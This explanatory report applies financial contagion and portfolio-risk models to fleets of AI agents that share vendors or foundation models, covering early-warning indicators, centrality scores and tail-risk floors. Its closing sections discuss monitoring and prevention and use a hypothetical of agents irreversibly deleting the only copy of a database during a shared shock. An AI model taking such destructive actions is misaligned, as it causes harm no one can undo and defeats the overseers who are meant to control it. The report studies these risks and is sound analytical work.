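Whether Dutch interbank data showed an early warning of the 2008 crisis depended on the baseline. Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, studied quarterly exposures between Dutch banks from 1998 to 2008. The network changed abruptly in 2008, without warning, when compared with random networks of the same density, but gradually from 2005 when the random networks also preserved each bank's number of links. The early signal disappeared when they reconstructed the network from partial data on each bank.

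Markose, Eterovic and Gatkowski (2015), in *Early Warning and Systemic Risk in Global Banking*, compared exposure and price data for 19 national banking systems from late 2005 to 2013. Their exposure index, which uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the network of cross-border bank lending, gave a warning before the 2007 crisis. Three indices based on share prices tended to move during the crisis. The exposure index also showed the Belgian and Portuguese banking systems becoming more vulnerable before major banks there failed. This is some of the best evidence for exposure data, but the sample begins less than two years before the crisis, so it has few quiet quarters in which to count false alarms.

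*Does financial connectedness predict crises?* (Minoiu, Kang and colleagues, 2015) examined banking crises in many countries. It found that a crisis was more likely after a country's own financial connections had increased and its neighbours' connections had decreased.

Chinazzi, Fagiolo and colleagues (2012), however, found in *Post-Mortem Examination of the International Financial Network* that better-connected countries generally suffered less in 2008, probably because they could spread the shock among more partners. Countries that were central but outside the closely linked core were at greater risk. They also note that early-warning research has mostly tried to explain the severity of crises, because their timing is "much more difficult to forecast".

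### Bank shares and bank loans around 2008

Brunetti, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Interconnectedness in the interbank market*, provide the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of network. They had records of 464,772 loans made between 212 banks from January 2006 to December 2012 on e-MID, an electronic market where European banks lend to each other, mostly overnight. For each month, they drew an arrow from each bank to every bank it had lent to.

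Only 54 of the banks had publicly traded shares. For these, Brunetti and colleagues built a co-movement network with Billio and colleagues' method, using three-year windows of monthly returns. The two networks moved in opposite directions:

| Period | Possible links present: shares | Possible links present: loans | Banks in largest connected group: shares | Banks in largest connected group: loans |
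|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 to August 2007 | 4.2% | 6.4% | 34% | 48% |
| August 2007 to September 2008 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 44% | 41% |
| September 2008 to April 2009 | 10.6% | 4.2% | 71% | 24% |
| April 2009 to December 2012 | 12.6% | 4.1% | 77% | 18% |

A connected group here is a set of banks that can all reach one another by following the arrows. Share prices alone suggested that the banks were becoming more tightly linked, while the loans showed that they were becoming less so.

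Banks doubted that others would repay them and kept their cash, so lending links disappeared. Meanwhile, investors sold bank shares at the same time, so the shares moved together. In *Bank network shifts signaled financial crisis* (Kelley, 2018), Shawn Mankad, one of the researchers, attributes the rise in correlation to everyone selling at once. Selling of this kind would be a common cause, so the arrows between banks in the share network need not represent anything that passed from one bank to another.

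Craig and Saldías's *Spatial Dependence and Data-Driven Networks of International Banks* suggests that share prices may help map the links between banks. After they removed strong common factors from banks' returns, the remaining network had many of the features that other researchers had found in confidential exposure data. The networks could share these features and still link different banks.

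Some of the changes in both of Brunetti and colleagues' networks have less to do with the crisis. The share network stayed dense until the second half of 2011, when September 2008 dropped out of the three-year windows. They report similar results with daily returns and 44-day windows, so the long windows cannot explain the whole rise. In the lending network, the average number of banks trading each day fell from 129 to 69. The network measures account for the number of banks, but some lending may have moved from e-MID to other channels.

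Eigenvector centrality would have been confusing as a warning. Its average in the loan network fell from 0.017 to 0.011 in the year before Lehman's collapse, then jumped to 0.090 afterwards. When Brunetti and colleagues repeated the analysis with only 54 of the more active banks, most measures followed similar patterns, but eigenvector centrality spiked more frequently and often at different times. Someone who sees only part of a network could easily get a false alarm from it.

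They also tested whether each network could forecast eight monthly series, such as industrial production and how much more interest Spain paid than Germany on ten-year bonds. For each series, they fitted a regression to the 36 months up to December 2008, predicting the next month's value from the current value and four network measures: density, clustering, the average distance between banks and the size of the largest connected group. They then made forecasts one month ahead from January 2009 to March 2010.

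The loan network gave smaller errors for seven of the eight series. Five of those differences were statistically significant, four of them only at the 10% level. The eighth series was the gap between EURIBOR, the rate at which banks lend to each other, and a nearly risk-free rate. This gap is a common measure of strain on banks. The share network's typical error for it was 0.23, against 0.79 for the loan network.

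The networks' fit to past data was a poor guide to how well they forecast. Both had fitted the EURIBOR gap about equally well up to 2008. The share network had fitted Spain's extra interest better than the loan network, but its forecasts had twice the loan network's error.

Brunetti and colleagues conclude that loan networks forecast liquidity problems while correlation networks "forecast financial crises". Their forecasting test does not support the second claim, which Kelley repeats. The forecasts began four months after Lehman's collapse, and none of the eight series marks the start of a crisis. The published results compare the two networks with each other but not with a forecast from each series' current value alone, so it is unclear how much either network added.

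Predictive relationships can also reverse. Before Lehman's collapse, measures of the US share network helped predict the European ones in seven of ten tests, and the European measures never helped predict the US ones. Afterwards, the European measures helped predict the US ones in six of ten tests, and the reverse was true in only one. A monitor built on the earlier pattern, using US measures to predict trouble in Europe, would have been unreliable after the collapse.

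### The 2020 crash

Researchers got a second major crisis to study when markets crashed at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ciciretti, Nandy and colleagues (2025), in *An early-warning risk signals framework to capture systematic risk in financial markets*, calculated four weekly signals from hourly futures prices. Two were the shares of variance explained by the largest eigenvalue and by the next four, much like absorption ratios. The other two were the average and spread of eigenvector centrality in a minimum spanning tree. They report that the signals separated high-risk periods from calm ones and could improve a simple trading strategy.

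Separating risky weeks from calm ones is easier than giving advance warning. The analysis covered two 52-week periods, each starting eight weeks before a date treated as the market's low, one in October 2008 and the other in March 2020. Nobody could have chosen those periods in advance, and they leave out most of the quiet years, when false alarms could have occurred.

The paper calls its final test out-of-sample, but the test used 1,000 artificial data sets generated by a neural network. These can show whether a result is sensitive to small changes in the data, but they can't replace a test on a crisis that the researchers had not seen.

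The pandemic also shows a limit of any price-based warning. The shock came from outside the financial system, so prices could react only once investors saw the virus as a threat. A network might still have shown beforehand how widely such a shock would spread.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Financial crises are rare, so even a good indicator would have the same trouble with false alarms as the weekly monitor of AI systems described earlier. If 2% of months come shortly before a crisis, an indicator with the same 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones over 1,000 months. About 14% of its alarms would be correct.

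The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for half of the alarms to be right. Measuring a rate that low requires data from many years without a crisis, but Joseph and colleagues had 11 yearly readings.

Hit rates are just as hard to measure from one crisis. An indicator that would catch only one crisis in five has a 20% chance of catching the single crisis in a study. If researchers try ten such indicators, all independent, the chance that at least one catches it is about 89%. So it is not surprising that several published indicators moved before 2008, and their number is weak evidence that any of them will move before the next crisis.

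A 14% chance of a crisis is still seven times the usual 2%, so an alarm this good could justify a precaution that would save more than about seven times its cost in a crisis. Asking banks for extra data might qualify, but forcing them to sell assets probably would not. No indicator here has been shown to perform even this well on crises its designers had not seen. For now, the record better supports using networks to decide which institutions to examine closely, though Billio and colleagues found only a small advantage over chance even there.

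## Which nodes are dangerous when failure spreads from one to the next?

Which node in a network is most dangerous depends on how failures spread, so a centrality score is useful only if it reflects that process. A fault might weaken at every step, stop at any node with a backup, or spread by chance. Economists have modelled all three among banks. The same models can describe AI agents that use one another's output, although parts of them don't apply.

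### When a fixed fraction of each loss passes on

In the simplest model, each node passes a fixed fraction a of its loss to every neighbour. The star from earlier has a vendor in the middle and four applications around it, and for now we assume losses travel both ways along each link. If a is 0.3 and the vendor loses 10% of its capacity, each application loses 3%. Each application then passes 0.9% back, so the vendor loses another 3.6%, and the cycle repeats with smaller losses. Across all five nodes, the losses eventually add up to 34.4% of one node's capacity, or 3.44 times the original loss.

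You can get this figure without following the rounds. Let H be the total damage from one unit of loss at the hub, and L the total damage from one unit of loss at a leaf, meaning one of the outer nodes:

H = 1 + 4aL

L = 1 + aH

With a = 0.3, H is about 3.44 and L is about 2.03. For a network of any shape with a table of links A, the same calculation is a matrix inverse:

(I − aA)⁻¹ = I + aA + a²A² + a³A³ + …

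The identity matrix I represents the original loss, and each later term adds the damage one step further on. The sum of a node's column is the total damage from a unit of loss at that node. In the star, this sum equals the node's Katz centrality with α = a, so Katz centrality measures damage directly when failures spread this way.

As with Katz centrality, the sum is finite only if a times the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1, so a must be below 0.5 for the star. Damage grows quickly as a approaches that limit. At a = 0.45, the total damage from a loss at the vendor is 14.7 times the original loss.

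In *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) derived a model of this kind from banks' balance sheets. If a borrower loses 10% of its equity (its assets minus its debts), its lenders write down their loans to it by 10%. A bank with £100 million of equity that has lent the borrower £30 million therefore loses £3 million, or 3% of its equity, so a is 0.3 for that loan. They proved that a shock dies out if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these fractions is below 1, and that at least one bank defaults if it is above 1, however small the shock.

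The researchers then simulated a 0.5% fall in the value of the outside assets of 183 European banks. Contagion between the banks multiplied the direct loss by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. The banks that could do the most damage were also the most vulnerable. The data included only each bank's total lending and borrowing, so the researchers based these results on 100 plausible networks they generated.

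The figure of 3.44 holds only for small losses, because a node can't lose more than everything it has. If the vendor fails completely, each application loses 30% but the vendor can't lose any more, so the total is 2.2. An earlier version of DebtRank (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) avoided counting the same loss repeatedly by letting each bank pass on distress only once. Bardoscia and colleagues found that this can miss a good deal of damage in networks with loops. Their method gave losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large for the European banks.

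Loops matter for AI systems too. Faults spread from a vendor to the applications but seldom back. If losses travel only from supplier to user, the vendor's damage score is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 and each application's is 1. The damage is finite for any value of a because no losses return to the vendor. Agents that call one another can create loops, for example if the refund checker sends questions back to the summariser.

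New links can make a loop-free network unstable. Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017), in *Network models of financial systemic risk*, describe a study that started with a loop-free lending network and added links at random, while keeping each bank's total lending the same. The new links spread each bank's loans more widely, which is normally considered prudent, but they also formed loops and could push the largest eigenvalue above 1.

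When the model is applied to AI, the lender corresponds to the agent that uses an output and the borrower to the agent that produces it. The fraction a is then the share of a fault that passes from one agent to the other. Developers would have to estimate it by inserting known errors and measuring how much they degrade the next agent's work. Equity has no close counterpart, because it gives every bank's losses a common unit, and no such unit exists for a summary that is somewhat worse than usual. Loans also lose value as soon as the borrower seems less likely to repay, whereas an agent's work gets worse only when it receives a bad output.

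### When a backup can stop the failure

Many failures don't weaken gradually. A bank either pays its debts or defaults, and its lenders survive if they have enough money to cover the loss. The standard model of this is Eisenberg and Noe's clearing model, which works out what each bank can pay when all debts fall due at once. Caccioli and colleagues give its central equation:

pᵢ = min(eᵢ + Σⱼ Πⱼᵢpⱼ, p̄ᵢ)

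Here pᵢ is what bank i pays, p̄ᵢ is what it owes, eᵢ is its cash from outside, and Πⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's payments that goes to bank i. Each bank pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise pays out everything it has.

Suppose bank A owes bank B £100 million but has only £60 million. B has £20 million in cash and owes bank C £90 million. After A pays what it has, B holds £80 million and falls £10 million short. B would have had £30 million to spare if A had paid in full, so only £10 million of A's £40 million shortfall reaches C. If C has at least £10 million to spare, the cascade ends there. In the linear model, some of the loss would always pass on.

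This model redistributes losses but doesn't amplify them. Caccioli and colleagues cite a proof that contagion in this setting adds little to any bank's chance of default, and studies of real banking systems that found a few failures were unlikely to set off a chain of others. Chains of unpaid debts may therefore matter less in practice than forced sales, in which a bank in trouble sells assets, lowering their price and hurting every other holder.

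Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, used a simpler rule that is easier to apply to AI. As Caccioli and colleagues describe it, a bank's loans to other banks are all the same size, and it recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults. The bank fails when the share of its borrowers that have defaulted exceeds its capital divided by the total of these loans. If its capital is 18% of the total, a bank with five borrowers fails after one default, because it loses 20% of the loans. With six borrowers, it would lose only 17% and survive.

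A fallback protects an AI system as capital protects a bank. Suppose each of the four applications has a second supplier and needs only one of its two suppliers to work. If the vendor fails, none of the applications fail, but the vendor still has four links and a linear damage score of 2.2.

Now suppose both suppliers run in the same data centre. With a = 0.3, the data centre's damage score is

1 + 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.3² = 2.32

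The 8 is the number of routes from the data centre to the applications, two for each. The data centre's score is barely higher than the vendor's 2.2, yet its failure takes down both suppliers and all four applications, while the vendor's failure takes down nothing else.

Simulation is a better guide to which nodes are dangerous than any standard centrality score. You write down what each system needs in order to work, remove one node and count how many others fail. You also have to remove nodes in combination, because a system with two suppliers may survive losing either one but not both. A network of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more nodes are removed at once.

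A fallback supplier protects against fewer kinds of failure than capital does. Capital covers any loss of money, whatever caused it, but a second supplier would have done little to stop the £400 refund. The partial payments in Eisenberg and Noe's model also have no obvious counterpart among AI systems, since a failed request usually returns nothing useful. Gai and Kapadia's assumption that lenders recover nothing fits better.

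Real systems may fall between the linear and threshold models. Caccioli and colleagues describe a rule that connects them, in which a borrower that has lost a fraction h of its equity reduces the value of its loans by

f(h) = h e^(−β(1 − h))

At β = 0 this is the linear rule, and lenders lose half of what they lent to a borrower that has lost half its equity. At β = 5 they lose only 4%, and at very high β they lose almost nothing until the borrower fails. Outages of AI systems probably resemble the high-β case, while a gradual decline in answer quality probably resembles the low-β case.

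### When failure spreads by chance

An agent that reads a faulty output may miss the error and pass it on. If ten agents read each output and each has a 15% chance of doing this, one failure directly causes 1.5 others on average. This average is the branching ratio, b.

If b is below 1, the average cascade, counting the first failure, has

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

failures. That is 5 at b = 0.8 and 10 at b = 0.9. If b is above 1, the sum has no limit.

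To find how far a large cascade reaches, suppose that any of n nodes can cause any other to fail with probability b/n. Let S be the share of nodes that eventually fail, so there are nS failed nodes. A node survives only if none of them brings it down, which has probability (1 − b/n)ⁿˢ. For large n this is very close to e^(−bS). The share that survives is 1 − S, so

S = 1 − e^(−bS)

S = 0 is always a solution. When S is small, the right-hand side is approximately bS − b²S²/2, which gives a second solution, S ≈ 2(b − 1)/b². This second solution is positive only if b is above 1, so b = 1 is the threshold for a large cascade. Solving the full equation gives S ≈ 0.18 at b = 1.1, 0.58 at b = 1.5 and 0.80 at b = 2.

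In this model, S is also the chance that a single failure starts a large cascade, so a network can look safe even after it has crossed the threshold. At b = 1.1, about 82% of single failures die out. After five separate failures, there is still a 38% chance that none has spread widely.

The change is also hard to see from below the threshold. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, raising b from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the average cascade from 5 agents to 10, which few people would notice. Raising it further to 1.1 creates an 18% chance that the next failure takes down about 1,800 agents. Similarly, Gai and Kapadia call financial systems "robust-yet-fragile" because contagion may be unlikely but extremely widespread when it happens. They argue that the financial system's ability to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to the future.

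Hubs lower the threshold. If pₖ is the share of nodes with k links, z is the average number of links and q(k) is the chance that one failed neighbour brings down a node with k links, then

b = (1/z) Σₖ k(k − 1) pₖ q(k)

A failure is k times as likely to reach a node with k links as a node with one, and it can then spread along the other k − 1. If every node has four links and the same q, the branching ratio b reaches 1 when q is 33%. If half the nodes have one link and half have seven, the average is still four, but b reaches 1 when q is 19%.

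More links can also protect a network if its nodes fail by Gai and Kapadia's rule. With links placed at random and a ratio of 18%, one failure can bring down only nodes with five or fewer links. The branching ratio is then about 1.7 when nodes average two links, 1.9 when they average three, and 0.9 when they average six. A network can therefore be too sparse or too dense for a large cascade, although Caccioli and colleagues note that simulations put the boundaries in slightly different places than this formula does.

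The least realistic assumption for AI agents is that failure is permanent. Banks that default in these models stay in default, but an operator can often restart an agent in minutes. The equation for S also assumes that every agent is equally exposed to every other, whereas most agents probably deal with the same few partners.

### When dense links help and when they hurt

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that the same dense links can absorb a small shock and spread a large one. In its main model, a loss hits one bank in a network where each bank owes the other banks the same total amount. Each bank also owes money to senior creditors outside the network, such as depositors, who must be paid first.

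Suppose ten banks have large debts to one another, and each has £1 million to spare after paying its senior creditors. If every bank owes an equal amount to each of the others and one bank loses £7.5 million, it falls £6.5 million short. Its nine lenders lose about £0.72 million each, and all survive. If each bank instead owes all its interbank debt to the next bank in a ring, the second bank takes the whole £6.5 million loss. It fails and passes on £5.5 million, and the cascade continues until seven banks have failed.

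A loss of £12 million is more than the £10 million that all ten banks have to spare. In the fully linked network, the first bank is £11 million short, so each lender loses at least £1.22 million, and all ten banks fail. Splitting the banks into two separate groups of five would save half of them:

| Network of ten banks | Failures after a £7.5 million loss | Failures after a £12 million loss |
|---|---|---|
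| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank linked to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

After a large loss, banks in separate groups do better than banks in a fully linked network because the senior creditors of the group where the loss starts absorb more of it. In the fully linked network, the other banks' spare money goes towards the loss before those creditors lose anything.

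Two standard centrality scores, Katz and eigenvector centrality, are the same for every bank in all three networks, because all ten banks lend and borrow the same total amounts. Yet after the smaller loss, the failure of one bank brings down anywhere from zero to six others. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that eigenvector centrality and Bonacich centrality, a close relative of Katz, would be appropriate only if losses spread linearly.

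For large shocks, they propose harmonic distance. The distance from bank i to a distressed bank j is

mᵢⱼ = 1 + Σₖ (yᵢₖ/y) mₖⱼ

where yᵢₖ is what bank k owes bank i, y is the total that other banks owe bank i, and the sum leaves out k = j. Imagine starting at bank i and repeatedly moving to one of the current bank's borrowers, chosen in proportion to how much it owes. The harmonic distance is the average number of moves needed to reach bank j. Every bank closer to j than a certain threshold fails, so the most dangerous bank is the one closest to all the others.

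In the fully linked network, every distance is 9. If each bank makes only 1% of its loans to the other group of five, the distance is about 8 within a group and 106 between groups. A large loss is therefore likely to stay in the group where it started.

The closest AI counterpart to this model is traffic between providers. When one provider goes down, its users switch to others, which need spare capacity to serve them. Ten providers can easily share the traffic of a small one, but the traffic of a very large one might overload them all. The social media guess about ChatGPT's failure on 3 September, if correct, would be an example. Users whose requests the remaining providers refuse resemble the senior creditors, because their losses keep the failure from spreading further. But providers can choose whom to refuse, whereas the law sets the order in which a bank must pay its debts.

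The model fits wrong answers much less well. A loss of £6.5 million shared equally among nine lenders costs each about £0.72 million, but nine agents that read a wrong figure each receive the whole error. Dense links would absorb the error only if the agents checked the figure against other sources. Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that dense links absorb small shocks may therefore not apply to agents that trust what they read without checking it.

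They also found that the threshold for each bank's loss falls when several banks suffer losses at the same time. If ten banks each have £1 million to spare, the threshold is £10 million when one bank suffers a loss, but only £2 million each when five banks suffer equal losses. A shared cause that weakens several AI systems at once could therefore make a dense network dangerous even when each loss is small.

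### Rankings change as risk rises

Even within one network, the most exposed nodes may change as conditions worsen. Bartesaghi, Benzi and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-dependent centrality in economic and financial networks*, based a score on a model of infection in which nodes never recover:

R = (I + ζA + ζ²A²/2! + ζ³A³/3! + …)1

The final 1 is a column of ones, so the formula adds up all the routes that start at each node, giving longer routes less weight. The parameter ζ is the level of outside risk. The ranking provably matches degree when ζ is close to zero and eigenvector centrality when ζ is very large.

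In one example network, a hub has six neighbours, five of which have no other links. The sixth, agent C, also links to agent Y, which has two further neighbours with no other links. Y has three links and C has two, so Y ranks higher at low risk. C overtakes Y once ζ exceeds about 0.4, because longer routes through the hub then count for more.

Bartesaghi and colleagues calculated the score for about 100 large US stocks, using minimum spanning trees built from six months of returns. As they raised ζ from 0.01 to 1, the standard deviation of a stock's rank averaged 2.3 places in early 2001, 4.3 at the end of 2007 and 4.8 at the end of 2008. In the tree for the end of 2007, the consulting firm Accenture rose from 61st to 11th as ζ increased. They appear to weight each link by its distance, which would give the least correlated neighbours the strongest links, so these shifts are hard to interpret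 as contagion.

*Risk-dependent centrality in the Brazilian stock market* (Alexandre, de Moraes and Rodrigues, 2021) reports similar shifts. In the first half of 2008, the telecoms company TIM fell from 9th to 107th as ζ rose, while the airline Gol stayed first. Rankings were more sensitive to ζ when share prices were falling, but the correlation between this sensitivity and average market returns was only −0.22. Both were measured over the same six months, so this isn't evidence of advance warning.

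The score also did little to identify which companies would suffer. Bartesaghi and colleagues used it to classify 332 US companies by whether the value they created for shareholders rose or fell as a crisis eased, and were right about 60% of the time. They measured that accuracy on the same companies they used to fit the classifier, after choosing which borderline cases to leave out.

Among AI agents, ζ would combine how easily an error passes between two agents with how long it has been spreading. Degree would matter most in the first minutes of an incident, and eigenvector centrality later. The model doesn't include recovery, so it is most realistic before operators start repairs. Nobody has a direct measure of ζ for a fleet of agents, and the researchers chose the values they used for companies. An operator could instead rank the agents for a range of ζ values and first protect those that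 stay near the top.

### Choosing a score, and why it gives no date

The choice of score should follow from the mechanism:

| How failure spreads | Suitable measure of a node's danger |
|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of every loss passes on | Katz centrality or DebtRank |
| A node fails only when its backups run out | Simulated removal, alone and in combination |
| By chance, at low risk or soon after the start | Degree |
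| By chance, at high risk or after a long time | Eigenvector centrality |
| Large losses pass through debts | Harmonic distance |

The table omits betweenness centrality because that measure counts only shortest paths, and a failure can spread along every available route. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) likewise warns that such measures may be hard to justify for financial contagion.

None of these rankings can predict when a failure will happen. In the two-way star, raising a from 0.3 to 0.45 increases the damage from a loss at the vendor from 3.44 to 14.7, but the vendor ranks first in both cases. Tracking quantities that describe the whole network, such as the branching ratio or the spare capacity of all providers, would be more informative. Bardoscia and colleagues suggest that regulators monitor the largest eigenvalue for this reason. Even that would show only that the next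 failure could spread widely, because the model does not include what starts a failure.

Battiston and colleagues offer some evidence that a damage score can rise early enough to serve as a warning. They studied the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. DebtRank measures the share of the network's value that one institution's default would affect. Its average rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at the crisis's peak. They report that DebtRank was the only one of four measures to show a clear response well before the peak.

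But loans between the institutions were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues instead used the shares that the institutions held in one another at the end of 2007. They kept the same set of links throughout and made them stronger as the institutions' market values fell. The rise in DebtRank therefore came from falling share prices, which were already public, not from changes in who depended on whom.

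## What changes when many systems fail from one shared cause?

A vendor outage can take down many applications even if none of them uses another's output, so cutting the links between them would not help. Lenders face a similar problem when a recession makes many borrowers default at once. They have a standard way to calculate how much of that risk remains no matter how many loans they make, and two economists have recently applied it to AI agents. The same reasoning explains why centrality can be used to find a dangerous shared supplier but usually can't be used to predict when it will fail.

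### A larger portfolio removes only the separate risks

Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, imagines an economy with a 25% chance of recession, a 50% chance of ordinary conditions and a 25% chance of expansion. A borrower's probability of default is 2% in a recession, 1% in ordinary conditions and 0.4% in an expansion, which averages 1.1%. In a recession, a bank with ten such loans could easily have no defaults, but a bank with a million would lose almost exactly 2% of them. Holding more loans averages out the borrowers' individual risks, but not the effect of the recession, because it affects them all.

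Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, uses a continuous scale instead of three states. The fortunes of borrower i depend on a common factor Y and on the borrower's own luck Zᵢ, which are independent and normally distributed:

Xᵢ = √ρ Y + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ

Here ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers. Each defaults if X falls below a threshold, which is set so that the overall chance of default is p. For any given Y the defaults are independent, so a very large portfolio loses the share

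p(Y) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ Y) / √(1 − ρ) )

where N(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and N⁻¹ is its inverse.

If p is 1% and ρ is 0.4, the bank loses about 0.13% of its loans when Y is at its average. In the worst outcome in a thousand, it loses about 31%. Vasicek calculates that the bank needs capital of 11.0 times the standard deviation of its losses to survive all but that outcome. If losses followed a normal distribution, 3.1 times would be enough.

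Adding loans to a portfolio reduces risk most when the portfolio is small. In Vasicek's approximation, a portfolio of n equal loans with correlation ρ behaves like an infinitely large one with correlation ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. For ρ = 0.4, that is 0.46 with ten loans and 0.406 with a hundred, so further loans make almost no difference.

Gordy proved that separate risks average out even if loans differ in size and quality and depend on several common factors, as long as no single loan dominates the portfolio. If there is only one common factor, each loan's contribution to the risk of a large portfolio depends on that loan alone, but with two factors it also depends on the other loans. For example, a bank that lends only in the US gains no diversification by merging with a similar US bank, but it does by merging with a European one if the two economies don't always move together. Gordy calls the assumption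 of a single factor "empirically untenable".

The same is true of AI systems with several vendors. Another application on vendor A adds more risk to a fleet that already relies on A than to one that relies mostly on B, so no score for the application alone can capture the risk it adds.

### Banks that each diversify can become alike

Suppose two independent assets will each end the year worth between £0 and £100 million, with every value equally likely. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than £10 million. If each of two banks owns a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If each instead owns half of both assets, each bank's chance of failing drops to 2%. But the banks now hold the same assets and always fail together, so the chance that both fail doubles to 2%.

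*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that full diversification is not the best choice when a joint failure does more harm than the same failures at different times. The best amount of diversification may then be very low.

For AI systems, the result depends on how an application uses its vendors. Suppose two vendors are each down 1% of the time, independently. If two applications each rely on a different vendor, both are down 0.01% of the time. If each application can run on either vendor, they are still both down 0.01% of the time, and neither is ever down alone. A true backup therefore avoids Wagner's trade-off. If each application needs both vendors, for example because one vendor's model checks the other's work, both are down 1.99% of the time.

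Selling can make the losses from shared assets much worse. Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012), in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, modelled banks that owe one another nothing but hold some of the same assets. Each bank's capital equals 5% of its investments, which are split equally among its assets. If one asset falls by 35%, a bank with six assets loses 5.8% of its investments and fails, while a bank with eight loses 4.4% and survives. A failed bank sells everything, which lowers the prices of its assets and may cause other holders to fail.

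In a simulation of 10,000 banks and 10,000 assets, large cascades occurred only between two limits, as in Gai and Kapadia's model. Here the limits were on the number of assets each bank held. Banks with very few assets overlapped too little to spread losses, and banks with many could survive losses on any one of them. Near the upper limit, large cascades were rare but brought down almost every bank.

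This model combines a common cause with a cascade. The first fall in price hits every holder at once, and their sales then spread the damage. In AI systems, the common cause is a fault in a shared AI model. The cascade has a weaker counterpart, because an application that stops working usually puts less load on its vendor. The exceptions are applications that keep retrying failed requests and users who switch to another provider and overload it.

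### A floor under the risk of a fleet

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the lenders' argument to agents that share a foundation model, the large general model on which developers build applications. Both are economists at the US Federal Reserve, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They write the harm from agent k as

Lₖ = aₖMB + ξₖ

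B is 1 if a shared shock occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock, and aₖ is agent k's exposure to it. The last term, ξₖ, is the agent's own harm, which averages μ. Theorem 2.4 assumes that exposures average 1 in a large fleet, and that the agents' own harms are independent of one another and of the shock and have the same distribution, with finite variance.

The theorem concerns the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent. If the tail is the worst share t of cases, and p is no larger than t, then as the fleet grows the expected shortfall approaches

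Mp/t + μ

In the proof, the agents' own harms average out to μ by the law of large numbers, leaving MB + μ, which equals μ without the shock and M + μ with it. The tail of worst cases includes every case with a shock, so shocks make up a fraction p/t of the tail and add Mp/t to its average.

Suppose the shared shock has size 1 and a probability of 1%, other harm averages 0.02, and the tail is the worst 5% of cases. A fifth of the tail then contains a shock, so the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the tail, is at least 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 however many agents there are. The expected loss across all cases is only 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.

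It would help if each agent had its own independent shock of the same size and probability. The table compares the two cases, assuming that other harm follows an exponential distribution, as in Nagaraj and Lee's simulations:

| Number of agents | Expected shortfall: one shared shock | Expected shortfall: separate shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

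The expected loss is 0.03 throughout, but at 10,000 agents the fleet with the shared shock has about seven times the other's tail risk.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative. Their example assumes a 3% chance of a shock and other harm of 0.15, which gives a floor of 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18. They simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents and got 0.752, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents.

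The probability of a shock is the hardest number to estimate, and the floor is very sensitive to it. An operator who has seen no shared shock in 100 periods can't rule out a probability of 3% per period. With the other numbers from the worked example, the floor could then be anywhere from 0.02 to about 0.6. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide event or none, and recommend testing a range of assumptions.

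Exposure also varies more than you would expect from an average of 1. Copilot lost very few requests overall on 29 July because its other models kept working. If we calculate the floor by assuming that a vendor's failure completely stops every system using it, the result will be much too high for a fleet with good backups.

The choice of tail can hide the benefit of using more vendors. Suppose the fleet is divided equally among vendors whose shocks are independent, each with a probability of 1%:

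| Number of vendors | Floor for the worst 5% of cases | Floor for the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

With two vendors, shocks are half as large but about twice as frequent. They all still fall within the worst 5% of cases, so the average loss across those cases doesn't change, but the average across the worst 1% is lower. A regulator who looked only at the worst 5% might wrongly conclude that a second vendor was pointless.

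### Can monitoring lower the floor?

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and later detection cannot remove the floor, and that regulators should limit dependence on any one foundation model in advance. Theorem 2.4 doesn't include monitoring, so it can't show whether monitoring could remove the floor. If monitoring let operators switch models sooner and halved the harm from each shock, the floor in the worked example would fall from 0.22 to 0.12.

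Their stronger argument concerns harm that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database. For this they derive a separate floor:

θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c)p/t

Here θ is the size of the harm. An agent normally causes the harm with probability φ₀, but during a shock the probability is φ if the agent is in the exposed fraction g of the fleet. The strength of prevention, c, runs from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, θ is 1, φ₀ is 1%, φ is 50%, p is 3% and the tail is the worst 5%. The floor is 0.304 if the whole fleet is exposed (g = 1) and there is no prevention (c = 0). Halving either g or 1 − c lowers it to 0.157.

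Monitoring does not appear in this formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it acts only after the harm is done, and the conclusion that it can't help follows directly from that assumption. A monitor that holds a large payment until a person approves it would count as prevention in their scheme. An early warning could also count as prevention if operators used it to suspend agents' permission to delete data. The result therefore doesn't rule out useful warnings, only reliance on alarms that sound after the data is gone.

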